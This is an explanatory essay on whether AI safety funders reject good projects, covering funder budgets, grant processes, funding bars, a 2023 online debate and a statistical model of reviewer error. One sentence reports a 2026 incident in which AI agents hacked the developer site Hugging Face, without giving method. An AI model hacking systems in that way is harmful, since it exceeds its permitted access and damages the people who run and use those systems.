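# Do AI safety funders systematically reject projects that would do good?

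## Who funds AI safety work, and how do they decide?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because developers lose control of a system or because someone misuses it. The companies that build the systems do much of this work, and governments do some. Charities, university groups and people working alone do the rest. They rely largely on philanthropy, and a small number of organisations give out most of that money.

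Projects seeking AI safety funding differ enormously in size. A software engineer may want $20,000 to live on while moving into safety research. Training programmes need money to teach newcomers, and policy groups need it to draft rules and brief officials. Research organisations ask for far more. In 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

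Few of these projects could support themselves commercially. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes this to competition: a company that makes its AI more capable profits quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. A study that makes every company's systems a little safer also benefits firms that paid nothing for it, so each has a reason to let another pay. Some safety research does have commercial value, but companies tend to keep that work in-house. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. This leaves outside groups with more of the work that nobody can sell. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, for example, runs on grants, including $36 million from Coefficient in November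 2025, although OpenAI brought it in to analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

### The main funders

The table below draws on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information. The table counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. A dash means no figure is available.

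| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Unsolicited applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to the foundation Good Ventures and other donors | $409M | $1B | 232 | Mainly under open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 0 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | – | No; occasional calls |
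| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | – | By email; most get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | – | $100M | – | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for two wealthy donors | $35M | $64M | 88 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | 0 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | ~$15M | $40M | – | No |
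| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 27 | Only under calls; none open |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | ~$0 | $11M | ~0 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | ~$10M | – | Yes |
| Manifund | Platform where donors choose among public proposals | $6M | $8M | 144 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 20 | Yes |

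Coefficient's row matters most, but its 2025 figure is uncertain. Manifund got $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and building institutions). The AI list also includes governance and policy grants, a part of the programme described in Ohio State's *Event Recap*, which may account for some of the gap. The public lists are also incomplete, since they omit the Resolution grant. The sources agree more closely for 2026. Coefficient reports that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to the same work, and Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams, expected about that much from Good Ventures alone when he wrote *AI safety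 is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) in May.

The next figures down are less certain. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. It had not published a list of recipients by November. Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its areas of interest.

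AI safety funding is highly concentrated, even allowing for large errors in these figures. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 giving in the table, or 69% using its own lower figure for what it gave. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and other funders have arrived or grown. The funding is even more concentrated by donor than by organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest.

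Applicants without connections can apply for much less money than the totals suggest. The six funders with a plain "yes" in the last column expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the table's total. Coefficient also takes applications through open calls and its capacity-building team's general form, but most of its grants begin with its own staff. Several of the open funders make only small grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totaling $9.15 million, or roughly $7,000 each, and the Transformative AI Fund seldom gives more than $300,000. If Coefficient rejects a group that needs $2 million a year, the group therefore has few other places to apply, though Longview or Macroscopic may still find it.

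In the older debate, Coefficient appears under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. The couple chose not to hire their own grantmaking staff. In an account published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna recalls that they wanted research and recommendations other donors could use too. The project became Open Philanthropy, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its mission stayed the same, but it set out to advise more donors, and programmes that had mainly served one couple became funds that outsiders could pay into. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, from malaria to farm animals, and that more than $200 million of this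 came from donors other than Good Ventures.

### From first contact to decision

Suppose two researchers want $1.5 million to start a group that tests whether an AI model's written reasoning matches the way it reaches its answers. They might answer a public call for proposals, or an investigator at Coefficient (the staff member who handles a grant from start to finish) might hear of them and get in touch.

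Passive grantmaking means evaluating the proposals that arrive, while active grantmaking means seeking out people and projects, or designing a project and recruiting a founder for it. Muehlhauser, who calls the passive kind "opportunistic", says his team's active work is to find a critical gap in the field, headhunt someone able to fill it, and then help that person set up quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing old grants. But his team moved towards it as its members came to expect powerful AI sooner, and closed a public call for applications to free up time. With a call like that closed, the two researchers could lose their chance to apply before anyone had assessed their idea.

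If they do make contact, the usual route has five stages, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The first is triage, in which the investigator talks with the researchers and, if interested, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient says it does this to avoid asking for detailed information unless the grant has a good chance of going ahead. This spares applicants wasted work, but it also means that many refusals must rest on a conversation and a page or two of notes. Proposals from an open call, and renewals of a similar size, sometimes skip triage.

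A full investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator looks at what the group would do, why it might matter, what could go wrong, and how the group would use grants of different sizes. A longer write-up then goes to the approvers, who usually decide within a week or two. The applicants don't have to do anything more unless the discussion changes the plan.

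Coefficient's approval of a grant is only a recommendation. Good Ventures or another partner holds the money, carries out legal checks and gives formal approval. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approves are funded, and most of the exceptions are grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone, so in practice the investigator and a few senior colleagues decide. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits outside universities, and 76 days for universities abroad. After payment, the investigator checks in with most grantees, commonly every six months, and reassesses the grant when it comes up for renewal.

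Senior staff at Coefficient Giving do not have to share the investigator's enthusiasm for a grant. *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes an older rule that let up to 40% of a programme officer's portfolio consist of grants that senior colleagues could imagine supporting if they knew more, even if the case had not persuaded them. Up to another 10% could be "discretionary" grants, which needed only basic checks. During 2026 Coefficient moved further in this direction. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Just 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up a safety institute.

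Smaller funders have shorter application processes. The GTR fund asks for one to three pages and a CV and aims to respond within 21 days, while BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Manifund also gives individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement, which is called regranting. SFF pools the valuations of several part-time evaluators through a procedure it calls the S-process.

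### The funding bar and counterfactual impact

To pass the last internal stage, a proposal has to look better than other uses of the money. The funding bar is the minimum expected good per dollar that a funder will accept. Coefficient can quantify its bar in global health, where each dollar should create as much value as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year, Forbes India reports. It has no such number for AI safety. Nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe, so staff set intermediate goals, compare proposals by judgement and rank them. The bar is then a cutoff in that ranking, which falls when the funder has more money and rises when competing proposals are better, so an unchanged plan could fail one year and pass the next.

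A project can therefore be net positive, meaning that it would probably do more good than harm, and still fall below the bar. Muehlhauser lists this as one reason why organisations his colleagues rate highly still have funding gaps. Coefficient expects to keep turning down "many proposals, even good ones" to prioritise its most important bets.

Funders also try to judge counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have funded an excellent project anyway, a grant to it does little more than free that donor's money for something else. Counterfactual impact is hard to estimate when a grantee has several backers. The research organisation FAR.AI gathered over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and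 two others as principal supporters. If one of them had declined, the others might have covered the loss or taken the refusal as a warning. The harm done by a rejection is uncertain for the same reason, since it depends on whether another donor funds the project.

### The money in 2026

Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Total giving in the table rises from roughly $570 million to about $1.85 billion in a year, although gaps in the 2025 column exaggerate the increase. Coefficient's staff say they are hurrying because they think AI capable of transforming society may be only a few years away. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to spend that money well.

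Much of that wave would come from Anthropic. The company began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces the charitable promises attached to its stock. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company will match each share given with up to three more. These commitments, including the match, were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. The seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the offer price.

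The funders in the table expect their giving in 2026 to total the equivalent of slightly more than 1% of the $144 billion. But nobody has set aside even that much for independent safety groups. Anthropic has suggested using its fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular populations and help for workers whom AI displaces, but it has announced no timetable. Employees can give to any charity, and groups working on global health and animal welfare are preparing for the same windfall, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes. In its listing documents, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force.

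Forecasts for the wider wave of funding are less certain. The widely repeated figure of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, for all causes, assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public and that donors spend a tenth of their new charitable assets each year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that relying on this money makes the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

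Little of the Anthropic money can reach grantees soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to hold part of their stock until November 2027. Some of what employees donate once they can will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum yearly payout.

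## What is the claim that funders reject good projects?

In spring 2023, AI safety groups could expect far less money than before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed the previous November, along with a group of funders, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced what Open Philanthropy could give. Kat Woods, of the small nonprofit Nonlinear, kept meeting people who were discouraged because a funder had rejected them. She told them that a rejection did not mean their idea was bad. An argument followed on Facebook, and several people who worked for the funders took part.

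### The exchange in 2023

Woods was announcing a new scheme in which Nonlinear (2023) would pass a single application to about 50 funders, for grants ranging from a few thousand dollars to several million. In a similar effort after FTX collapsed, Nonlinear had shared applications with about 30 donors, who gave out roughly $500,000 in total. It thought the sharing might have quadrupled the number of people who received money. If so, donors had been missing projects they were willing to fund, though that wouldn't show how well those projects turned out.

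On Facebook, Woods wrote that evaluation is noisy and that even the best funders make mistakes. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy replied that a substantial fraction of rejected applications seemed harmful, not just poor value. Caleb Parikh then asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the past year. Parikh ran EA Funds, whose Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many small AI safety grants. He believed funders already had enough money that a good part of what they rejected was either harmful, in their own view, or unlikely to achieve much.

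Woods did not name a rejected project. She said the most common case was a group that received some money but less than it needed. She added that the big funders "will often be wrong", no matter how good they are at their jobs, because they get poor feedback, have different goals and work in a very inefficient market.

Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, gave Parikh a more concrete answer. He wanted more money for the Center for AI Safety, another organisation to test AI models, a new regranting programme, and pay of about $150,000 a year for independent researchers. He also wanted a lower bar for unsolicited applications. He said funders would have made some of these grants a year earlier, and he was confident that they were net positive. Another participant, Akash, suspected that funders lost more value through people who never applied.

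Larsen described rejected projects that evaluators could recognise as worthwhile but did not have the money to fund, whereas Woods was mainly concerned with projects whose worth evaluators had failed to see.

### Woods's argument in steps

Woods gave a longer version of her case in the comments under Nonlinear's announcement. Engineers know why bridges stay up, she argued, so a few experts can pick good bridge-builders. Nobody really knows why start-ups succeed. Even Y Combinator, which she thought might be the best judge of start-ups in the world, sees most of its bets fail and misses many good companies. An AI safety funder is worse off still, because it has no profit figure to check its guesses against. Her argument can be set out like this:

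1. Start-up investors eventually learn which companies made money, yet even the best investors pass over many that succeed. (Empirical.)
2. AI safety funders learn much less about whether the projects they backed did any good. (Empirical.)
3. People who learn less about how their past choices turned out make more mistakes in later ones. (Empirical.)
4. Funders have different goals and notice different kinds of talent, so one may dismiss a project that another would think excellent. (Empirical, though whose goals are better is a question of values.)
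5. When a large funder turns down a good project, other donors often fail to pick it up. (Empirical.)

*Conclusion:* large funders often turn down good projects, and many of those projects never get the money they need.

To support her point that funders' judgement differs, Woods plausibly guesses that someone who has spent a career in universities may be good at spotting academics and poor at spotting entrepreneurs. She also notes that a single person often decides on an application, and that this person may be tired or may misread it. She argues that the market is inefficient because, in her experience, applicants often know of only one or two funders and give up after one refusal. A commenter who agreed with her had heard that new groups without personal connections never get started because funders keep asking why nobody else has funded them. These are anecdotes, and another commenter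 had repeatedly heard big funders say the opposite, that everything worth funding already had money and that the field lacked good people.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. Poor feedback should lead a funder to back weak projects as well as refuse strong ones. How many strong projects it refuses also depends on how many apply, which Woods doesn't estimate.

The comparison with start-ups also mixes two standards. An investor regrets missing a company because it would have earned more than the investments made instead. Woods often applies a much lower standard, which is whether a project would do more good than harm. She guessed that it would be rare for more than half of 100 informed, well-meaning people to call a proposal net negative. That may be right, but a project can pass this test and still be a poor use of scarce money.

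### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint that funders reject good projects can mean any of the following:

- Funders decline net positive projects.
- Funders decline projects that would have cleared their own bar if they had known the projects' value. Such a refusal is a *wrongful rejection*.
- Funders' mistakes lean against particular kinds of project.
- A different way of deciding would do better overall.

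A limited budget is enough to make funders decline net positive projects. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and the projects that would do more good than harm cost $150 million in total. Even a funder who knew the exact value of every project would have to turn down projects costing $50 million. That funder would reject no project wrongly, would make no mistakes that could be biased in one direction, and could not improve its choices by changing its procedure. The other three claims therefore do not follow from a tight budget, and each needs its own evidence.

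Suppose, for example, that a funder's bar is 10 units of good per $1 million, and that new money later lowers it to 3. The table shows what happens to four projects that cost $1 million each.

| Project | Real value | Funder's estimate | With a bar of 10 | With a bar of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | Rightly declined | Rightly funded |
| B | 14 | 8 | Wrongly declined | Rightly funded |
| C | 2 | 12 | Wrongly funded | Wrongly funded |
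| D | −5 | −5 | Rightly declined | Rightly declined |

Project A is net positive, but with a bar of 10 the same $1 million would do at least 10 units of good elsewhere, so funding A would waste at least 6. Once the bar falls to 3, declining A becomes a mistake, because the funder is paying for projects that do less good than A. With the bar at 10, Project B is a wrongful rejection that loses 4 units, because B would do 14 and the money does 10 elsewhere. With the bar at 3, B gets funded even though the funder still underestimates it, so extra money can make up for some poor judgement, though no amount makes D worth funding.

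The same reasoning applies to groups that receive only part of what they asked for, which Woods gave as her most common example. If a group's first $1 million would do 15 units of good and its second only 4, a funder with a bar of 10 units per $1 million should pay for the first and refuse the second. The funder has made no error, even though the group can rightly say that it could do more good with more money.

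### How far real bars have moved

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023). The fund was short of donations while demand grew. Bergal (2023) counted 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023, and estimated that the threshold adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year.

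The fund's managers made up examples of typical grants at different budgets to show donors what their money would buy. With about $5 million over six months, they might pay a legal researcher $2,500 to write about how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety. They would need about $10 million before spending $2,000 to send a student to present an alignment paper that they did not think especially important. They ruled out anything they expected to do net harm, however much they raised. They therefore considered even the student's trip net positive, but would have refused to fund it at the August 2023 threshold.

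In November 2023, about half a year after he asked Woods for examples, Parikh and his colleague Linch Zhang published disguised versions of ten promising applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly turned down for lack of money. One applicant wanted $30,000 to write a report urging investors to press technology companies on AI safety. Another, a policy fellow in Washington, needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, to become eligible for government jobs. The ten projects would have cost $467,000 in total. They bear out Larsen's point that good projects were going unfunded, but they don't show that the fund had misjudged anyone, because its managers thought these projects were promising when they turned them down.

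Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for funding. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, says its staff reviewed nearly all the grants they had made over 18 months to reduce risks from AI and pandemics and to build the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They ranked the grants in tiers and chose a cutoff they could afford to maintain. About 45% of the money had gone to grants that would not meet the new bar. Karnofsky stressed that this did not make those grants bad.

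That cutoff could be in the wrong place even if staff judge every project correctly. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, a funder should set its bar at the value of the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. Open Philanthropy had no estimates good enough to do this, so it looked for a sustainable rate of spending instead. Under the new bar, its spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up its capital within about 20 years. It expected the number of good projects to grow faster than its money over the next few years and wanted to be able to pay for them.

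Larsen thought funders should spend much faster. He argued that if the movement had $10 billion and powerful AI was ten years away, it could reasonably spend $1 billion a year. He guessed that it was spending $100–200 million. The disagreement is about how much good saved money will do later. A funder who expects much better projects in a few years should save some money for them, but any money left unspent when dangerous AI arrives will not have helped people prepare for it.

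Coefficient's spending has since reached roughly the rate Larsen suggested, so it might now fund some proposals it rejected in 2023. But without a numerical bar, outsiders cannot tell whether its standard has fallen, or by how much.

### Evidence of misjudgement

There is some direct evidence that funders also misjudge projects. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy in late 2024, said that even its AI staff often disagreed about which grants cleared the bar. When two people apply the same bar to the same proposal and disagree about whether it passes, one of them must be wrong, but the mistake could as easily be approving a weak grant as rejecting a good one.

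Wrongful rejections are hard to count from refusals alone, because a funder may decline a project it rates highly. Muehlhauser said that his colleagues at Open Philanthropy often declined good or important work because another funder suited it better or because they had other priorities that quarter. He added that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined something were wrong.

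Many mistakes near the funding threshold probably do little harm. Parikh saw no sharp drop in quality between the applications that the Long-Term Future Fund just accepted and those it just refused. A year later, the fund's managers wrote in *The grant decision boundary* that they expected extra donations to fund projects of similar or slightly lower quality than those near the threshold. If a project worth 10.5 units loses its place to one worth 10, the loss is half a unit. Rejecting an outstanding project as a poor one does more harm, and the fund's scores are a weak guide to how often that happened. Managers carefully scored only the applications close to the threshold, so an excellent project that looked hopeless at first would have received a rough low score and little further attention.

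### Two meanings of "systematically"

The claim that funders "systematically" reject good projects could mean that they do so regularly, or that they are biased against certain kinds of project. Any funder with a bar above zero and more good proposals than money will regularly reject net positive projects. If its estimates are noisy, it will also regularly reject projects that actually meet its bar. But if those estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors won't necessarily hurt one kind of project more than another.

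Some mistakes consistently go in one direction. Suppose the funder in the example undervalued project B by 6 units because B was a public campaign, and did the same to every campaign it saw. A second reader would help if the first had been tired, but if both distrusted campaigns, they would agree and both undervalue B.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, made an argument of this kind in reply to Muehlhauser. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff needed to stay on good terms with Good Ventures, its main donor, and that repeated disagreements would strain that relationship. He therefore expected the staff's estimates to be least accurate on grants where Good Ventures had strong views about its own reputation. This could plausibly bias the estimates against certain projects, but Habryka did not compare them with results.

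Evidence that funders lean toward rejecting good projects would not show whether another procedure would do better. Woods wanted many people with independent views to consider each proposal. Suppose this procedure funded project B, worth 14 units, but also a $1 million project worth 2 that the original funder would have declined. The two projects would do 16 units of good, while the same $2 million would have done at least 20 at the old bar. The new procedure would therefore do less good overall despite correcting a wrongful rejection, even without counting the extra evaluators' time.

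Habryka wants to change who judges projects. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Chen, he argues that full-time grantmakers judge badly because they no longer do the kind of work they assess. He favours a process in which evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors then choose which evaluators to trust, and can see which grants another $1 million would pay for before they commit it. He has since built a version of this process, Lightcone Commons, and Manifund lists 15 part-time evaluators for it. Lightcone Commons had not published the results of its first round by 1 November 2026.

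## How often would a careful funder reject a project it should have backed?

Woods expected funders to be wrong often, but she did not estimate how many strong projects they turn down. A simple statistical model gives a rough answer based on the share of proposals a funder can afford to back and how closely its ratings correlate with the projects' real value. For AI safety, that correlation is a guess, but studies of reviewers in other fields suggest a range. Within that range, a funder that backs one proposal in ten would miss about 40% to 70% of the best tenth of proposals.

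### A model of selection

Imagine that a funder receives 1,000 proposals, all asking for the same amount, and has money for 100 of them. Each project has a true value, meaning the good that a perfectly informed evaluator would expect it to do. The funder sees only an estimate:

estimate = true value + error

The errors are random, average out to zero and are unrelated to the true values. Both true values and errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which most cases lie near the average and very few lie far from it. The funder ranks the proposals by estimate and backs the top 100. With perfect knowledge, it would have backed the 100 with the highest true values, so turning down any of those is a wrongful rejection.

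The number of wrongful rejections depends on the correlation between estimates and true values. A correlation of 1 means that the funder ranks every project correctly, and a correlation of 0 means that it might as well draw lots. If S is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the true values and N is the standard deviation of the errors, then:

correlation = S / √(S² + N²)

If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the errors' standard deviation is 1.73 times as large, the correlation is 0.5.

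If a funder's estimates have a correlation of 0.71 with true value, and it backs the top tenth of projects by estimate, it will miss about half of the projects that are truly in the best tenth. In standard deviations of true value, the best tenth of projects starts at 1.28 above the average. Errors spread the estimates out more widely, so the top tenth of estimates starts at 1.81. A project worth exactly 1.28 therefore gets a grant only if the funder overestimates it by at least 0.53, which happens 30% of the time. A project worth 2.33, at the start of the best hundredth, gets a grant unless the funder underestimates it by more than 0.51, so its chance is 70%. The average chance across the whole best tenth is 47%, which means the funder rejects 53% of the projects it should have backed.

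| Correlation of estimates with true value | Top 100 projects that the funder misses | Chance that a rejected project was in the true top 100 | Gain over drawing lots, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 | 3% | 90% |
| 0.71 | 53 | 6% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 68 | 8% | 50% |
| 0 | 90 | 10% | 0% |

The funder always makes 100 grants, so each time it rejects a project in the true top 100, it funds a weaker one instead. At a correlation of 0.71, 53 of its 100 grants go to projects outside the true top 100.

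Woods and Parikh could both be right under this model. At 0.71 the funder rejects 53 of the 100 strongest projects, as Woods would expect. But it rejects 900 proposals in total, so someone who went through rejected proposals, as Parikh did in his job, would find about 16 that deserved rejection for every one that did not.

Many of the mistakes are also small. A project right at the bar has a 70% chance of rejection, but one just good enough to be in the top 0.1% has only a 10% chance. This is why the funder can miss 53 of the top 100 projects and still get 71% of the gain from perfect selection. With a correlation of 0.5, the funder would reject that same top-0.1% project 38% of the time.

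The normal distribution may understate how much the best projects matter. Suppose the rankings stay the same, but the best tenth of projects would do about 76% of all the good. At a correlation of 0.71, the funder still misses 53 of those projects, and its grants do 55% of the total good instead of a possible 76%.

With a larger budget, a funder would miss a smaller share of the best proposals, because it could be less selective and would need less precision. If the same funder could back 200 of the 1,000 proposals, it would miss 43% of the 200 best.

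### Why funded projects disappoint

A funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a chooser should therefore expect its choices to turn out worse than estimated, even if its estimates are right on average across all the options. The paper's simplest example, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, each estimated with a typical error of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to another of their calculations confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen.

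In the model above, with a correlation of 0.71, the estimates for the 100 winning projects average 2.48 standard deviations above the typical proposal. Their true values average only 1.24, so half of their apparent advantage is luck. With a correlation of 0.5, luck accounts for three-quarters of the apparent advantage.

A funder that knows this can adjust its estimates by moving each one towards the average. At 0.71, it should move each one halfway. The funder can then predict more accurately what its grants will achieve, but it will still miss the same projects, because the adjustment doesn't change the ranking and the same 100 proposals get funded.

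The ranking does change if some projects are harder to judge than others. Suppose the average proposal is worth 4 units, the bar for funding is 10, and two projects both have estimates of 16. One comes from a group the funder knows well, so the funder removes only a quarter of the estimate's lead over the average, which leaves 13. The other comes from a newcomer the funder knows little about, so it removes two-thirds of the lead, which leaves 8, and rejects the project. That decision is correct on the evidence the funder has, but a funder that follows this policy will reject a larger share of excellent newcomers than of excellent groups it knows well.

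Discounting can also leave money unspent. Suppose the funder no longer aims for 100 grants and approves a project only if its discounted estimate reaches the true value of the 100th-best project. At a correlation of 0.71, it would approve just 35 of the 1,000 proposals. About 22 of those would belong in the top 100, so its grants would be better on average, but it would miss 78 strong projects instead of 53. It would also have nearly two-thirds of its budget left. Unless that money has an equally good use elsewhere or later, the funder should lower its threshold.

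### Stopping an investigation early

So far the funder has examined all 1,000 proposals equally closely, which no real funder has time to do. Coefficient decides many cases after a conversation and a short note, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave careful scores only to applications near their threshold. A commenter on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Akash's record of the 2023 Facebook exchange, explains why it makes sense to spend less time on some applications. An evaluator starts with a rough estimate and a wide range of plausible values, which narrows with further work. Once the entire 90% range is below the bar, a mistake is unlikely enough that the evaluator does better to move on to another application.

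A funder might require at least 10 units of good per $1 million and be considering a $1 million project. After a first look, the funder estimates that the project is worth 6 units, with a standard deviation of 2, so the 90% range is about 2.7 to 9.3. The chance that the project is really worth more than 10 is 2.3%, and a full investigation would change the decision only in those cases. Even if the investigation revealed the exact value, the average gain would be 0.017 units, which the funder could achieve elsewhere with $1,700. An investigation lasting a month or more costs more than that. If the first estimate had been 10, the same investigation would have been worth about $80,000, so the month would be better spent on a project like that.

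But if the funder dismisses 1,000 projects like the first one, about 23 of them would have cleared its bar, even though each decision to stop was sensible.

The rule works only if first impressions are as reliable as the evaluator thinks they are. If the standard deviation in the example is really 4, the project has a 16% chance of clearing the bar, and finding out whether it does would be worth about $33,000. An overconfident evaluator would stop anyway, and the mistake would be hard to discover because funders rarely follow up on projects they dismissed at a glance.

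Cheaper evaluation would make it worth investigating projects further before rejecting them. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which AI agents made over a thousand pairwise comparisons of research proposals to rank an entire pool. This took two days and cost about $200, while the usual first screening by people costs about $3,000. On more than 200 past applications, the AI rankings were as good as human reviewers at picking out proposals the organisation had gone on to fund. But the test cannot show whether either method catches wrongful rejections, because it counts the organisation's past choices as correct. The AI shortlist differed slightly from the human one, and nobody knows whether the projects that only the AI shortlisted were better.

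### How far reviewers agree

Researchers can rarely observe a proposal's true value, so they usually measure how much reviewers agree about it. The standard measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than disagreement about the same proposal. In the selection model, the square root of reliability is the correlation between the scores and the average score that a very large number of similar reviewers would give. A reliability of 0.5 therefore means a correlation of 0.71, and a reliability of 0.25 means a correlation of 0.5.

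The bleakest result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and had 43 scientists score 25 real applications. The scientists' scores showed no agreement, and the researchers concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

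*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed why this result does not describe NIH review as a whole. The NIH had funded all 25 of those applications on the first or second attempt, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another. Erosheva and her co-authors analysed 2,076 applications from the full range that the NIH receives. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two-thirds or so of the applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero. Some of that fall comes from using the same scores to select the best applications. Even so, reviewers seem much better at separating strong proposals from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones, which a funder that can back only a tenth of its applicants has to do.

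Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Half of the proposals had won funding on the first try, and the other half only after revision. With three reviewers per proposal, reliability was only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12. These reliability estimates are probably too low for NIH applications in general, since every proposal in the sample was good enough to win a grant eventually. The reviewers agreed most about the applicants themselves. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because past grants and publications are easy to count, which makes scores consistent whether or not they identify the best research.

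*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest of these studies, covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The average score from an application's reviewers, of whom there were typically three to five, had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently disagreed with their colleagues, so replacing them would not help much. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than others.

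By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who assessed applications for European Union research fellowships and training grants. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If so, the result may not conflict with the others. Reviewers who give every proposal a high mark will have similar scores, but those scores may still be a poor guide to which proposals are best.

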